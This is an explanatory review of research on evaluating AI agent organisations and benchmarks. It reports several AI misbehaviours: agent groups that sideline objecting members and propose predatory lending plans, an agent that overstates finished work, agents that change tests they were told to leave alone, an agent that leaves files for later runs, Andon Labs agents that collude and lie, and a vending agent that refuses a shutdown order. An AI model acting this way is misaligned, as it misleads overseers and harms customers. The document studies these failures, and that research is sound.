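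These experiments show that the rules helped the teams that wrote them. In the replacement test that followed, the researchers gave a fixed set of rules to new agents who were working on a different product and had none of the old code, messages or memories.

| What the new agents inherited | Test cases passed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.4% | 2.4 million |
| The rules as text | 34.6% | 2.6 million |
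| The same rules, enforced by software | 41.2% | 2.4 million |

This is good evidence that shared structure retained some ability, because newcomers with none of the authors' experience did better with the rules than without them, using almost the same amount of computing. The advantage of enforcing the rules over giving them as text is less certain, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6 points.

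All the new agents, including those that inherited nothing, ran on GPT-5.6 Terra. The experiment therefore shows that the rules work without their authors' memories, but not that the rules would work with another model. Du and colleagues leave transfer between models to future work.

Some of what the rules retain may also not depend on a group. When the researchers gave nine fixed rules to a single coding agent, its average score on 25 tasks from another benchmark rose from 64.2% to 70.9%. Those rules covered matters such as checking that test results are up to date, which helps an agent working alone, and they could equally be part of its harness. But a rule about who must review whose work is useful only in a group.

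On a third benchmark, one agent completed 26 of 47 pairs of related features. Two agents that split each pair completed 13, and two agents using Relic completed 28. Relic made up for the loss from splitting the work, but a lead of two pairs doesn't show that the two agents using it were better than one.

### An AI company designed in advance

Relic's agents write their own rules, whereas OneManCompany, the system described in *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), copies the structure of a human company. It has a human chief executive and a founding staff of agents responsible for personnel, operations, sales and executive assistance. When a project needs a skill that the staff lack, the personnel agent searches a market of ready-made agents and the human chooses from a shortlist.

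A managing agent divides each project into a tree of tasks. A reviewer must accept a result before any task that depends on it can start, and a task with subtasks is complete only when all its subtasks are complete. After three rounds of review, the decision goes to a higher supervisor. Limits on time and cost stop a project from running indefinitely.

The company is also meant to improve from one project to the next. After a project, the operations agent turns the staff's reports into standard procedures, which the software adds to the instructions of agents on later projects. Agents have a performance review every three projects. An agent that fails three reviews in a row goes on an improvement plan, and if it fails again, the company removes it and recruits a replacement.

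On PRDBench, a set of 50 software projects, OneManCompany had a success rate of 84.7%, compared with 69.2% for the best result in the benchmark's paper. The 50 projects cost $346 in total, or about $7 each. The system also produced an illustrated audiobook for $1.57 and a research survey for $16.26, so the design is not limited to programming.

However, the 15-point lead cannot be credited to the organisation. Yu and colleagues copied the other scores from the benchmark's paper, which tested other or unspecified models and did not report costs. OneManCompany's engineer and architect were Claude Code agents, so the natural comparison would be one such agent with the same model and budget. Yu and colleagues also did not test the company without its learning procedures. OneManCompany routinely replaces its members, which would make it well suited to the replacement test, but nobody has yet measured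 how much of its performance it keeps when they are replaced.

### Whether more computation explains the gains

A group of agents usually calls its model far more often than a single agent does, and more computation often improves results by itself. The group may therefore outperform a single agent even if its organisation contributes nothing.

This objection applies to Relic's comparison with a single agent. A team of eight could take up to eight times as many actions, because each member had one main action per step, and it used about twice as many tokens. The objection is weaker for comparisons between teams. An ordinary team of eight used 45.2 million tokens and completed 16.0% of the contracts, while Relic completed more with a sixth of the tokens. For two of the three models, the researchers also compared the teams at the point where Relic had spent no more than the team without rules,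 and Relic was still 7.5 points ahead.

The clearest evidence for the objection comes from debates, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed an experiment by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a simple vote among five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time. After the five agents debated, the figure was 71.5%, so the gain came from having five answers and the discussion reduced it.

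The same pattern appears across the nine studies in *PACE*. Of 123 comparisons in which a group beat a single answer, 53 no longer favoured the group when it was compared with a vote among independent answers. Groups were 4.2 points worse on average than votes or alternatives given the same budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the studies by hand and six of them were sceptical audits, so the average does not represent the whole field.

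Only two of the nine studies gave groups and single agents equal budgets. Kim and colleagues matched the number of iterations on programming and terminal tasks, and the groups did 4.2 points worse on average. Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) set equal limits on thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning, for questions that required several linked facts. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two benchmarks.

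| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Five kinds of group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 28.0–37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 33.3–38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7–42.3% |

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a group produces from C. Then

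I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Agents who summarise a document for each other can lose information about the answer but cannot add any.

The argument assumes that one agent has all the information and uses it perfectly, but real models can lose track of relevant material. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the text with random tokens, a group of agents that worked through the question in stages did better than the single agent.

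It also doesn't apply when the information starts out divided, as on Hutchins's ship, where nobody can stand on both sides at once. In a small experiment in *PACE*, five copies of an 8-billion-parameter model each received some of the clues to a puzzle with four possible answers. They were right 18.2% of the time after discussion and 7.7% when they voted without discussion. Both are worse than guessing, because the clues they all shared pointed to a wrong answer. One copy with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time. The case for a group is therefore strongest when confidentiality, the volume of material or a deadline prevents one agent from having all the information.

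### What a fair comparison requires

*PACE* gives a rule for comparing groups and alternatives with unequal budgets. An evaluator can conclude that organisation helps only if the group beats an alternative that had at least as much computation, and can conclude that it doesn't help if an alternative did as well with no more computation. The budgets don't have to be equal, but the evaluator should choose which resources to compare before seeing the results.

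For a debate with K agents and T rounds, the number of independent answers that would cost the same is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

The first term counts the answers that the agents write. The second accounts for reading the other agents' answers in every round after the first. In this term, r is the written answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, k is 15 + 8 = 23. A comparison with a vote among five answers would still favour the debate.

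Voting does not work when each attempt produces a different software project. For such work, *PACE* suggests producing several independent versions, then calling the model once more to read them all and write the final one. A single agent could also spend the budget on testing and revising its own work. With either method, it needs the same model, tools and information as the group, including the ability to run tests on its code if the group can. Developers who tried twenty team designs before finding a good one should also report the computation used in that search.

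Equal budgets matter when testing whether organisation causes the improvement. A company that is only deciding whether to buy a system can compare results, cost and speed directly. A group of agents working in parallel may be worth paying for because it finishes sooner.

### More effective and less aligned

The comparisons so far measure how much work a group gets done. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, also measured how groups behave. They gave twelve tasks to single agents and to groups running on the same model. They use "aligned" to mean following the developer's published rules, which for Claude models are in a document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution.

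In ten of the tasks, a client asks a consultancy for a plan, such as how to make consumer lending more profitable. Each scenario resembles a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchange emails, and one acting as communications director writes the proposal. The single agent instead receives a list of these roles and simulates their discussion. Seven language models then grade every proposal twice, once for business value and once against a rubric based on the constitution.

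The other two tasks are for a software team, in which a project manager divides up the work and programmers approve each other's code. One task is to recommend 50 news articles, scored on total views and the share of misinformation. The other is to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget, scored on the cost per patient and the share of cases missed. The single agent was allowed extra iterations.

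The table shows the group's average score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1. A negative ethics figure means the group behaved worse.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

In a blog post with the same title, Shen and colleagues give the scores for the lending task with Opus 4.1. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial health programmes, scoring 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The group planned to find customers in low-income postcodes and keep them refinancing their loans, scoring 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

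Refusals explain only part of the gap. On the original seven-point scale, the single agents scored 2.9 points higher than the groups on ethics in the consultancy tasks, and 2.3 points higher when refusals were excluded. People also judged the groups' proposals less ethical when they rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them, although only one person rated each proposal.

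Shen and colleagues offer two explanations, based on reading the transcripts. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. When some agents did object, others ignored their emails and stopped including them. In one news run, an agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the most misleading articles first. Of the 50 recommended articles, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for the single agent in the corresponding run.

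That example looks as much like a programming error as a choice of profit over ethics. The outcome is equally bad for readers, but better coordination might fix it without any change in the agents' values. The consultancy scores also overstate the trade-off somewhat, because proposals lose points under the business rubric if they switch to a "more ethical" problem, so a refusal that raises the ethics score also lowers the business score.

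The study did not match computation between the groups and the single agents either. A single agent told to keep improving its proposal until it had used as much computation as the group might also have drifted towards more profitable and less ethical plans. The experiment shows that these groups behaved differently from these single agents, but not how much of the difference comes from dividing the work.

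The gap also depends on the model. With GPT-4.1, single agents and groups both had low ethics scores. With GPT-5-mini, groups were often less effective than single agents because their members failed to format emails correctly. The original title, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, was too general for these results. The current title's "can be" is more accurate.

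### Why good agents can form a bad group

Inferring that a group of AI agents will behave well because each member does is a fallacy of composition. A safety test shows how an agent responds to what it sees. In a group, each agent may see only a harmless-looking part of a harmful plan. If an agent does object, its objection matters only if the others have to act on it.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the second point. Suppose an agent objects to a certain harmful plan 80% of the time. Working alone, it goes ahead in 20% of cases. Now suppose that five such agents decide independently:

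- If any one of them can stop the plan, it goes ahead only when all five fail to object, which happens in 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of cases.
- If the others can work around those who object, the plan needs only one willing agent, and it goes ahead in 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of cases.

Both groups contain identical agents. Copies of one model would tend to make the same judgement, so the real figures would be closer to 20%, but the direction of the effect would still depend on which agents can stop others. The consultancy resembled the second group because agents could leave objectors out of their emails.

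The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* extends the point to other safety properties, including corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people. For example, each agent might stop when a person tells it to, while the group carries on because another agent picks up the unfinished task.

Better agents can still make a better group. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and groups nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, both behaved better than with Opus 4.1, but the gap stayed the same. Testing the new model alone would not have shown in which tasks the gap would shrink.

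Evaluators who test the group directly must decide how many arrangements to test. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy that differed in hierarchy, size, roles and contacts. These features had little effect on the ethics scores, while the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered much more. A change of model or instructions is therefore a stronger reason to repeat the test than a new reporting line. However, those features do not include the power to stop a proposal, which accounts for the difference between 0.03% and 67% in the calculation above.

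## What counts as success in organisational work

In SWE-CoWork, the programming benchmark by Xuan and colleagues, the two leading agents passed about 63% of the tests of new functions but completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. Both figures come from the same runs, and they differ so much because each assignment has many requirements and counts as complete only if the agent meets all of them.

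*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes 101 assignments, each of which places an agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a briefing of about 200 words and has eight hours to complete the assignment. The requirements are spread across six colleagues on average, and the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files. GPT-6 Astra completed eight assignments, Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven, and none of the other nine models completed more than one.

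### What the agents left unfinished

Part of the problem was missing information. Xuan et al. analysed the runs of Opus 5.5 and found that it put 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it did not ask again.

Better information would not have been enough. Agents that received all the requirements at the start completed no more assignments. Astra completed eight either way, so few that the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but the detailed analysis supports the same conclusion. Opus already had the requirement in 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to one. In 49 runs it stopped with part of the assignment unfinished. *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны* (Antipov, 2026) describes a project that Opus declared finished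 although its own notes listed eight unsolved problems.

The agent's reports to its managers were also unreliable. Of the 826 requirements Opus reported as done, 255 (31%) failed their tests. A manager who knew this failure rate would still have to check all the work to find the faulty parts.

This analysis covers only one model. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified the behaviour. The researchers describe the links they found between behaviour and results as exploratory.

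### Four criteria

An exam question has a correct answer, and a model either gives it or does not. Work in an organisation has to meet at least four criteria, and a correct answer can fail all of them. Suppose a customer tells the online retailer's chat service that a new coffee machine leaks. The agent correctly concludes that the guarantee covers the fault and sends a replacement.

| Criterion | What it requires | What went wrong |
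|---|---|---|
| All duties met | The agent does everything it is responsible for, including what the request leaves out | It did not report the fault to finance, so the retailer cannot claim the money back from the manufacturer |
| Others' work unharmed | Colleagues and other customers are no worse off | It sent the last machine in stock, which a colleague had promised to someone else |
| Rules respected | The agent stays within its authority and keeps confidences | Replacements worth over $200 need a supervisor's approval, and it did not ask |
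| Time and cost within limits | The result is worth what it took to produce | It paid $90 for an overnight courier |

The customer is happy, and a test that looked only at this complaint would give the agent full marks.

SWE-CoWork applies these criteria unevenly. As Antipov explains, an agent completes an assignment only if it delivers everything and breaks nothing that worked before, which covers the first criterion and much of the second. The eight-hour limit covers time. Rules have less influence on the score. In 15 of 94 assignments that prohibited changes to existing tests, agents changed or deleted test code. The researchers score the software with private tests, so an agent can break this rule without losing marks.

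The first criterion also applies to how the parts fit together. Each of the 120 tasks in *WideSWE* (2026) requires changes in several code repositories to produce one feature or repair. The best configuration succeeded in 42.5% of them. Some agents changed all the necessary repositories but still did not deliver the requested feature or repair.

### The arithmetic of a perfect day

Some benchmarks combine the criteria by counting a day as a success only if everything went right. If an agent has n duties, does each one properly with probability p, and its failures are independent of each other, then

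P(perfect day) = pⁿ

With 20 duties at 97% each, this is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. At 99% each it is 82%.

| Reliability per duty | 5 duties | 20 duties | 50 duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 97% | 86% | 54% | 22% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To have a perfect day 95% of the time, an agent with 20 duties could miss only about one duty in 390.

All-or-nothing scoring turns small differences between good agents into large ones. In ORGWorld, the simulated workdays designed by Wong and colleagues, the best model solved 69.6% of the days and most models solved fewer than 20%. If each day had consisted of 20 independent duties, success rates of 69.6% and 20% would correspond to completing 98.2% and 92.3% of the duties, respectively.

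The same arithmetic makes the SWE-CoWork result less surprising. Assuming one run per assignment, Opus reported about eight requirements per assignment as done, and 69% of them passed. If failures were independent, all eight would pass in about 5% of assignments, and Opus completed 7%. The calculation is rough because it ignores requirements that Opus never reported, but it shows that moderate unreliability on each requirement is enough to produce a very low completion rate.

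Other benchmarks show similar gaps. The best weighted score in *ClawMark*, whose tasks last several simulated days, was 75.8, but no model completed more than 20.0% of the tasks in full. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents in a Stripe benchmark of payment software scored 78.1% on average, but 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

### When failures are connected

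Real failures are seldom independent. An agent that misreads the staff handbook in the morning may get ten things wrong by evening. How failures cluster can greatly change the number of error-free days, even if average reliability stays the same.

An agent with 20 daily duties and 97% reliability misses an average of 0.6 duties per day. If it never missed two on the same day, 40% of days would be perfect and 60% would contain one miss. If its misses always came together, 97% of days would be perfect, and it would miss all 20 duties on the other 3%. If its misses were independent, 54% of days would be perfect.

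A more realistic agent might misread its instructions on 2% of days and fail at every duty on those days. To average 97% overall, it must do about 99% of its duties on the remaining days, which gives it a perfect day about 80% of the time. By the all-or-nothing measure, this agent is much better than one with independent failures. A company might still reasonably prefer the agent with independent failures, because staff can usually repair one missed duty, while a day of wrong answers to every customer may do lasting damage.

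Duties can also interfere with each other, so an agent becomes less reliable as its workload grows. In Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work*, computer-using agents completed 16.7% of tasks under light loads and 8.7% when they had many tasks at once. These agents were weak, so the size of the drop may not apply to better ones. Even so, a success rate measured one task at a time can overstate how reliable an agent is over a full day. If an agent's reliability fell from 99% to 97% per task under load, the share of days on which it completed all of 20 tasks would fall from 82% to 54%.

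### When all-or-nothing scoring is too harsh

All-or-nothing scoring suits payroll, since a company that pays only 95% of its staff correctly has a serious problem. It also suits a software release that must work as a whole. It is less suitable for 20 separate refunds, because if the agent misses one, the other 19 customers still have their money and a supervisor can issue the missed refund the next morning.

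Errors in grading also accumulate. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of checks, a flawless agent will pass all 20 of a day's checks on only 82% of days. As the list of checks grows, the score depends more on the grader's reliability.

An average score can be high even when an agent makes a serious mistake. An agent that completes 19 of 20 duties but fails the other by emailing a customer's medical details to a stranger would score 95% if each duty had equal weight.

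*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) combines the two methods for 100 difficult programming tasks. An agent earns weighted partial credit, but it must also avoid the faults that would make a software maintainer refuse the change. For the retailer, this could mean credit for every complaint the agent settles and a score of zero for the day if it discloses a card number. The retailer has to choose which faults lead to a zero by deciding which mistakes it could not put right, because statistics can't determine this.

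### Reliability over repeated runs

An organisation usually needs an agent to do the same kind of work repeatedly, so evaluators measure how often it succeeds in all k attempts at a task. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) describes this measure, which is called passᵏ in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. For a single task on which independent attempts succeed with probability p, passᵏ equals pᵏ. For example, a monthly payroll that goes right 98% of the time has a 0.98¹², or 78%, chance of going right all year.

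Across many tasks, the average success rate is no longer enough to calculate it. Compare two agents that both succeed in 80% of attempts:

- The first has an 80% chance on every task. It succeeds five times in a row on 33% of them.
- The second always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest. It succeeds five times in a row on 80% of them.

The second agent is usually easier to use. If its managers can tell which tasks it fails, they can give those tasks to someone else, whereas they would have to monitor the first agent on every task. The first agent would be preferable only if the company could easily recognise a good result and try again after a bad one.

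Real agents are reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on others. On CoworkerBench, Astra 6.2 passed 68.2% of single runs. If it had the same chance of passing every task, it would have passed all three runs on only 32% of the tasks. It did so on 50%, so its failures fell disproportionately on particular tasks. On 80 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, no model earned full credit in all five runs. Pigott selected the tasks because current models found them hard, so this result is weak evidence about routine programming. It does show that an agent can have a respectable average score, 67.3% for the leading model, and still be dependable on very few tasks.

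### Net value

None of these measures includes what the work is worth or what it costs to check. A simple account does:

net value = value of accepted work − running cost − checking cost − cost of errors passed on

Errors passed on are the mistakes that reviewers miss and that later reach a customer or a colleague.

Suppose the retailer's agent drafts 1,000 replies a month, and staff read every draft before it goes out. A correct draft saves $5 of staff time. If staff reject a draft, they write the reply themselves, as they would have done without the agent. A wrong reply that reaches a customer costs $40 on average in refunds and further calls. The retailer then replaces the agent with a newer one that gets more drafts right. The new agent also writes longer and more convincing replies, so staff take more time to check them and catch only half the errors instead of nine in ten.

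| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 800 | 900 |
| Wrong drafts that reviewers catch | 180 | 50 |
| Wrong drafts that reach customers | 20 | 50 |
| Value of correct drafts | $4,000 | $4,500 |
| Running cost | −$200 | −$400 |
| Checking cost | −$1,000 | −$1,200 |
| Cost of errors passed on | −$800 | −$2,000 |
| **Net value** | **$2,000** | **$900** |

The agent's score has risen from 80% to 90%, but the company's monthly gain has fallen by more than half. The new agent would match the old one's gain only if the reviewers missed no more than 22 of its 100 errors.

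The support department might not notice the loss. If the warehouse and the finance department bear the cost of the errors, its accounts show a gain of $2,900 a month instead of $2,800. The same problem arises when a chat service closes conversations early and leaves customers to telephone. A measure of net value has to cover everyone who deals with the consequences.

The account also shows why honest reporting can matter more than a higher success rate. If an agent reliably marks the drafts it is unsure of, reviewers can skim the rest, which reduces both checking time and missed errors. If nearly a third of the work an agent reports as finished is faulty, as with Opus in SWE-CoWork, someone has to check everything.

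A company can look up its running costs and time its reviewers, but errors are harder to count because it may not learn about them until months later, and some are never found. The account also can't replace rules. If an agent earned $10,000 by revealing a secret and the company had to pay $5,000 in compensation, the breach would count as a net gain.

### Profit as the measure

Measuring success by profit appears to avoid the need to estimate each item, because sales, wages, refunds and fines all end up in the same accounts. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, uses this measure in real and simulated settings.

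In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models devise their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. The published tally lists 15 businesses, which have made 12 sales between them and have all lost money. A ranking by profit puts Exhibit Volume first because it has the smallest loss, $18, although it has sold nothing. Santa Picked Up ranks lower because it has lost $177, despite making four sales. Until some of the businesses make money, the ranking mostly reflects how little each has spent. With so few sales, a single large order could also overturn it. The time of year may matter too, since Santa Picked Up presumably does better in December than in March.

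Earlier experiments with real businesses show how much profit depends on who the customers are. Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's office with a version of Claude as the shopkeeper. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost for fun. The same agent might have broken even with customers who only wanted a snack. A business's profit or loss may also reflect human help. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit even though staff regularly intervened.

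Simulation makes fairer comparisons possible. In Vending-Bench 2, another Andon Labs benchmark, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is its average over five such years, which reduces the effect of luck. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* names Claude Opus 4.7 as the leader, though developers have released several stronger models since.

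The results of a simulation depend on how realistic its rules are. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, point out that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench, so an agent may win good terms with promises that no real supplier would believe. Their own benchmark calculates almost everything with fixed formulas. An agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising and pays for product development. Customers subscribe if the product's quality is high enough for its price. The agent has to infer what they would be willing to pay from sales records and complaints, while a competitor keeps raising their expectations. The score is the company's cash on the last day, and the simulation ends early if the money runs out.

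Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. The table shows five of the 16 models, all of them older than the current leaders.

| | Bankrupt runs | Final cash in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.37 million |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $0.04 million |
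| Fixed rules, no language model | not reported | $15.8 million |

The ranking uses each model's best of three runs, which favours models that take large risks. An investor with only one company to entrust to an agent cannot choose the best outcome afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol comes second with $11.3 million, but its other two companies went bankrupt around day 190. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, its average is about $3.8 million. Qwen and Kimi never went bankrupt, but they lost most of the starting money even in their best runs.

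The simple program at the bottom of the table beat every model. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts the company's computing capacity to recent use. The researchers chose its settings by trying many combinations in the same simulation and reporting the best, an advantage the models did not have. Even so, a large profit in the simulation does not require the long-term strategic thinking the benchmark is supposed to measure.

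Results also depend on the market and the harness. All the runs used the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulation's chance events, so they do not show whether a successful strategy would work in a different market. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the competitor made the task much easier. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both earned less in their makers' own coding harnesses, where they took fewer actions per day.

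Real businesses rarely allow a second attempt under the same conditions. ZenML reports that a café in Stockholm lost $6,000 under Gemini before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model. Nobody knows what the GPT model would have lost in the same months. To make such comparisons repeatable, Andon Labs copies the state of a real business into a simulation, a "digital clone", from which different agents can start. The simulated customers may still not react as real ones would.

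Profit is least useful for judging conduct. ZenML lists collusion, lying and power-seeking among the behaviours that Andon Labs has observed in its agents. Fixing prices with a competitor increases profit, at least until it is discovered. The groups of agents described earlier, whose consultancy proposals scored higher for business value and lower for ethics, would also look better if judged by profit. CEO-Bench cannot detect such conduct, because Chen and colleagues left out legal compliance to keep the runs affordable.

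Fortune (2026) tested Vendo, one of Andon Labs' vending agents, in its own office. Vendo lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once, which would eventually have affected its profits. It also refused when a member of staff told it to shut itself down and hand control back to a human. Vendo's accounts would not show whether this refusal was a failure. That depends on whether the person had the authority to give the order, because a vending agent should not shut down for just any customer who tells it to.

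### When an outcome is final

A score also depends on when it is measured. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol gradually let its customers go and had none by day 420, while Claude Opus 4.8 had lost all of its customers by around the middle of the simulation. Both still finished with more money than they started with. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the last week. These results are comparable in terms of cash on day 500, but only Fable 5's is encouraging about whether the agent built a company that could carry on.

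Casheekar and Tangirala distinguish two conditions that evaluators tend to take for granted when a run stops. The first is that the outcome is final, meaning that nothing later can change it. The second is that runs are separate, meaning that one run cannot change the conditions or result of another.

They demonstrated the difference with a fixed sequence of actions that involved no AI model and so could not vary. The sequence sent a service a request to save a value and ended as soon as the service acknowledged it. The service then saved the value immediately or after a delay of 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Scoring each run when the sequence ended gave 50 successes in 200 runs, all of them without a delay. Waiting for the service to finish before scoring gave 200 successes. When runs shared the service, a late save from one run spoiled the next in 150 of 200 pairs. Giving each run its own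 storage reduced this to zero.

Casheekar and Tangirala built the delays in, so these numbers do not measure how often published scores are wrong. But they also cite a real case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which an agent left instructions and files for later runs to find and use. When this happens, passᵏ can still be calculated, but it no longer describes k independent attempts.

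Delays are longer in an organisation. An agent may close a complaint with a refund that the bank rejects two days later, or satisfy a customer who disputes the payment the following month. "The record shows a refund", "the money arrived within a week" and "the customer did not complain again within 90 days" are three different outcomes, and an agent could achieve the first without the others. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend that evaluators state the outcome and the period in advance, and keep a record of open effects, listing each unfinished operation and how it could still change the result.

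Evaluators can report a result as final before every item on that list is in, provided all the remaining possibilities lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the retailer's account shows a net value of $2,000 for the month, with ten disputes still open that could cost $40 each. The final figure will be between $1,600 and $2,000, so the retailer can already conclude that the agent was worth its cost. It cannot yet say whether the month was better than the previous one, which ended at $1,800.

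A longer period captures more of the agent's consequences, but also more effects of other causes, such as a new competitor or a postal strike. After 90 days, the retailer may already be using a different model, so it can score the same month twice, once soon after the month ends to decide whether to keep the agent, and again when the disputes are settled. If the early scores predict the later ones over several months, the retailer has a reason to trust the next early score.

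## Firms that adopt AI

Work in a firm usually passes through several people, and AI speeds up only some of the steps. An agent can therefore save a retailer's staff thousands of dollars' worth of time without settling any complaints sooner. The firm's gain depends on how much of the total time went to the steps AI speeds up, and on whether the rest of the firm and its customers can absorb the extra output.

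### The bottleneck formula

Suppose settling a complaint takes ten hours of work: three in customer support, five in the warehouse and two in finance. If AI makes the support step five times as fast, that step takes 0.6 hours and the total falls to 7.6 hours, so the whole process is about 1.3 times as fast.

In general, if a step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

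S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With p = 0.3 and s = 5, S is 1/(0.7 + 0.06), or 1.32.

| Share of total time | Step twice as fast | Five times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 1.92 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.57 | 10.00 |

Even if support took no time, the retailer would settle complaints only 1.43 times as fast. A much better model may therefore make little difference to a firm that has already sped up the step where it uses AI.

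The formula treats the other steps as unchanged. It overstates the gain if the faster step creates work elsewhere, such as checking, and understates it if the firm rearranges the process, for example by sending replacements for cheap items without first searching the warehouse.

It also measures how long the firm takes to settle one complaint, not how many it settles in a week. If each department has one employee and complaints never run out, the company settles one every five hours, because the warehouse takes that long. Support now passes on a complaint every 36 minutes instead of every three hours, but the company's rate hasn't changed. The main effect is a longer queue at the warehouse.

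### Scientists with a backlog

Something similar may be happening in research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of the work, such as physical experiments. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

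If a scientist works 40 hours a week and every hour is equally useful, saving seven hours allows about 1.2 times as much work. But an hour saved on writing code does not create space in a crowded laboratory. Checking the AI's output also uses up some of the saved time. According to Codreanu's figures, quoted in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

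The survey relies on the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users. A growing backlog is not necessarily bad, because a laboratory that can test ten ideas a year may do better by choosing them from fifty than from twelve, if it can tell which are promising. Codreanu told Gamble, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), that the study had not examined the quality of the hypotheses. The survey gives some idea of where work piles up, but not of whether scientists are making more discoveries.

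### Workers measured one task at a time

Experiments with individual workers often find large gains, partly because they leave out the other steps in a firm's work. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave them tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or analysing a statistical test. The average task took about 26 minutes. Participants worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models, which Merali assigned at random. They earned $15 for an acceptable piece of work and another $15 if an experienced professional rated it at least 5 out of 7.

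| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic pay per minute | $0.69 | $1.24 | +81% |
| Average grade out of 7 | 3.32 | 3.91 | +18% |
| Pay per minute including bonuses | $0.73 | $1.79 | +146% |

The 146% depends partly on the payment rule. Improving a report from 4 to 5 doubled what its author earned, although a client might not consider the better report worth twice as much. AI added $1.58 per minute on analysis and writing, but on tasks that required several steps with other software it added $0.34, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants had only a text chatbot with few tools, so today's agents would probably help more with such tasks.

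These workers never had to wait for anyone, because they had the materials they needed and no colleague had to approve the result or act on it. In a real firm, a consultant who finishes reports twice as fast may just wait longer for the client's comments.

Merali found that models trained with more computation produced better work when they worked alone. When people used the models, the quality of the finished work did not improve from one generation to the next, although people did finish sooner. Merali concludes that users settled for work that was good enough. A better model therefore did not reliably lead to higher-quality work, even for one person using a chatbot.

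### From written code to used software

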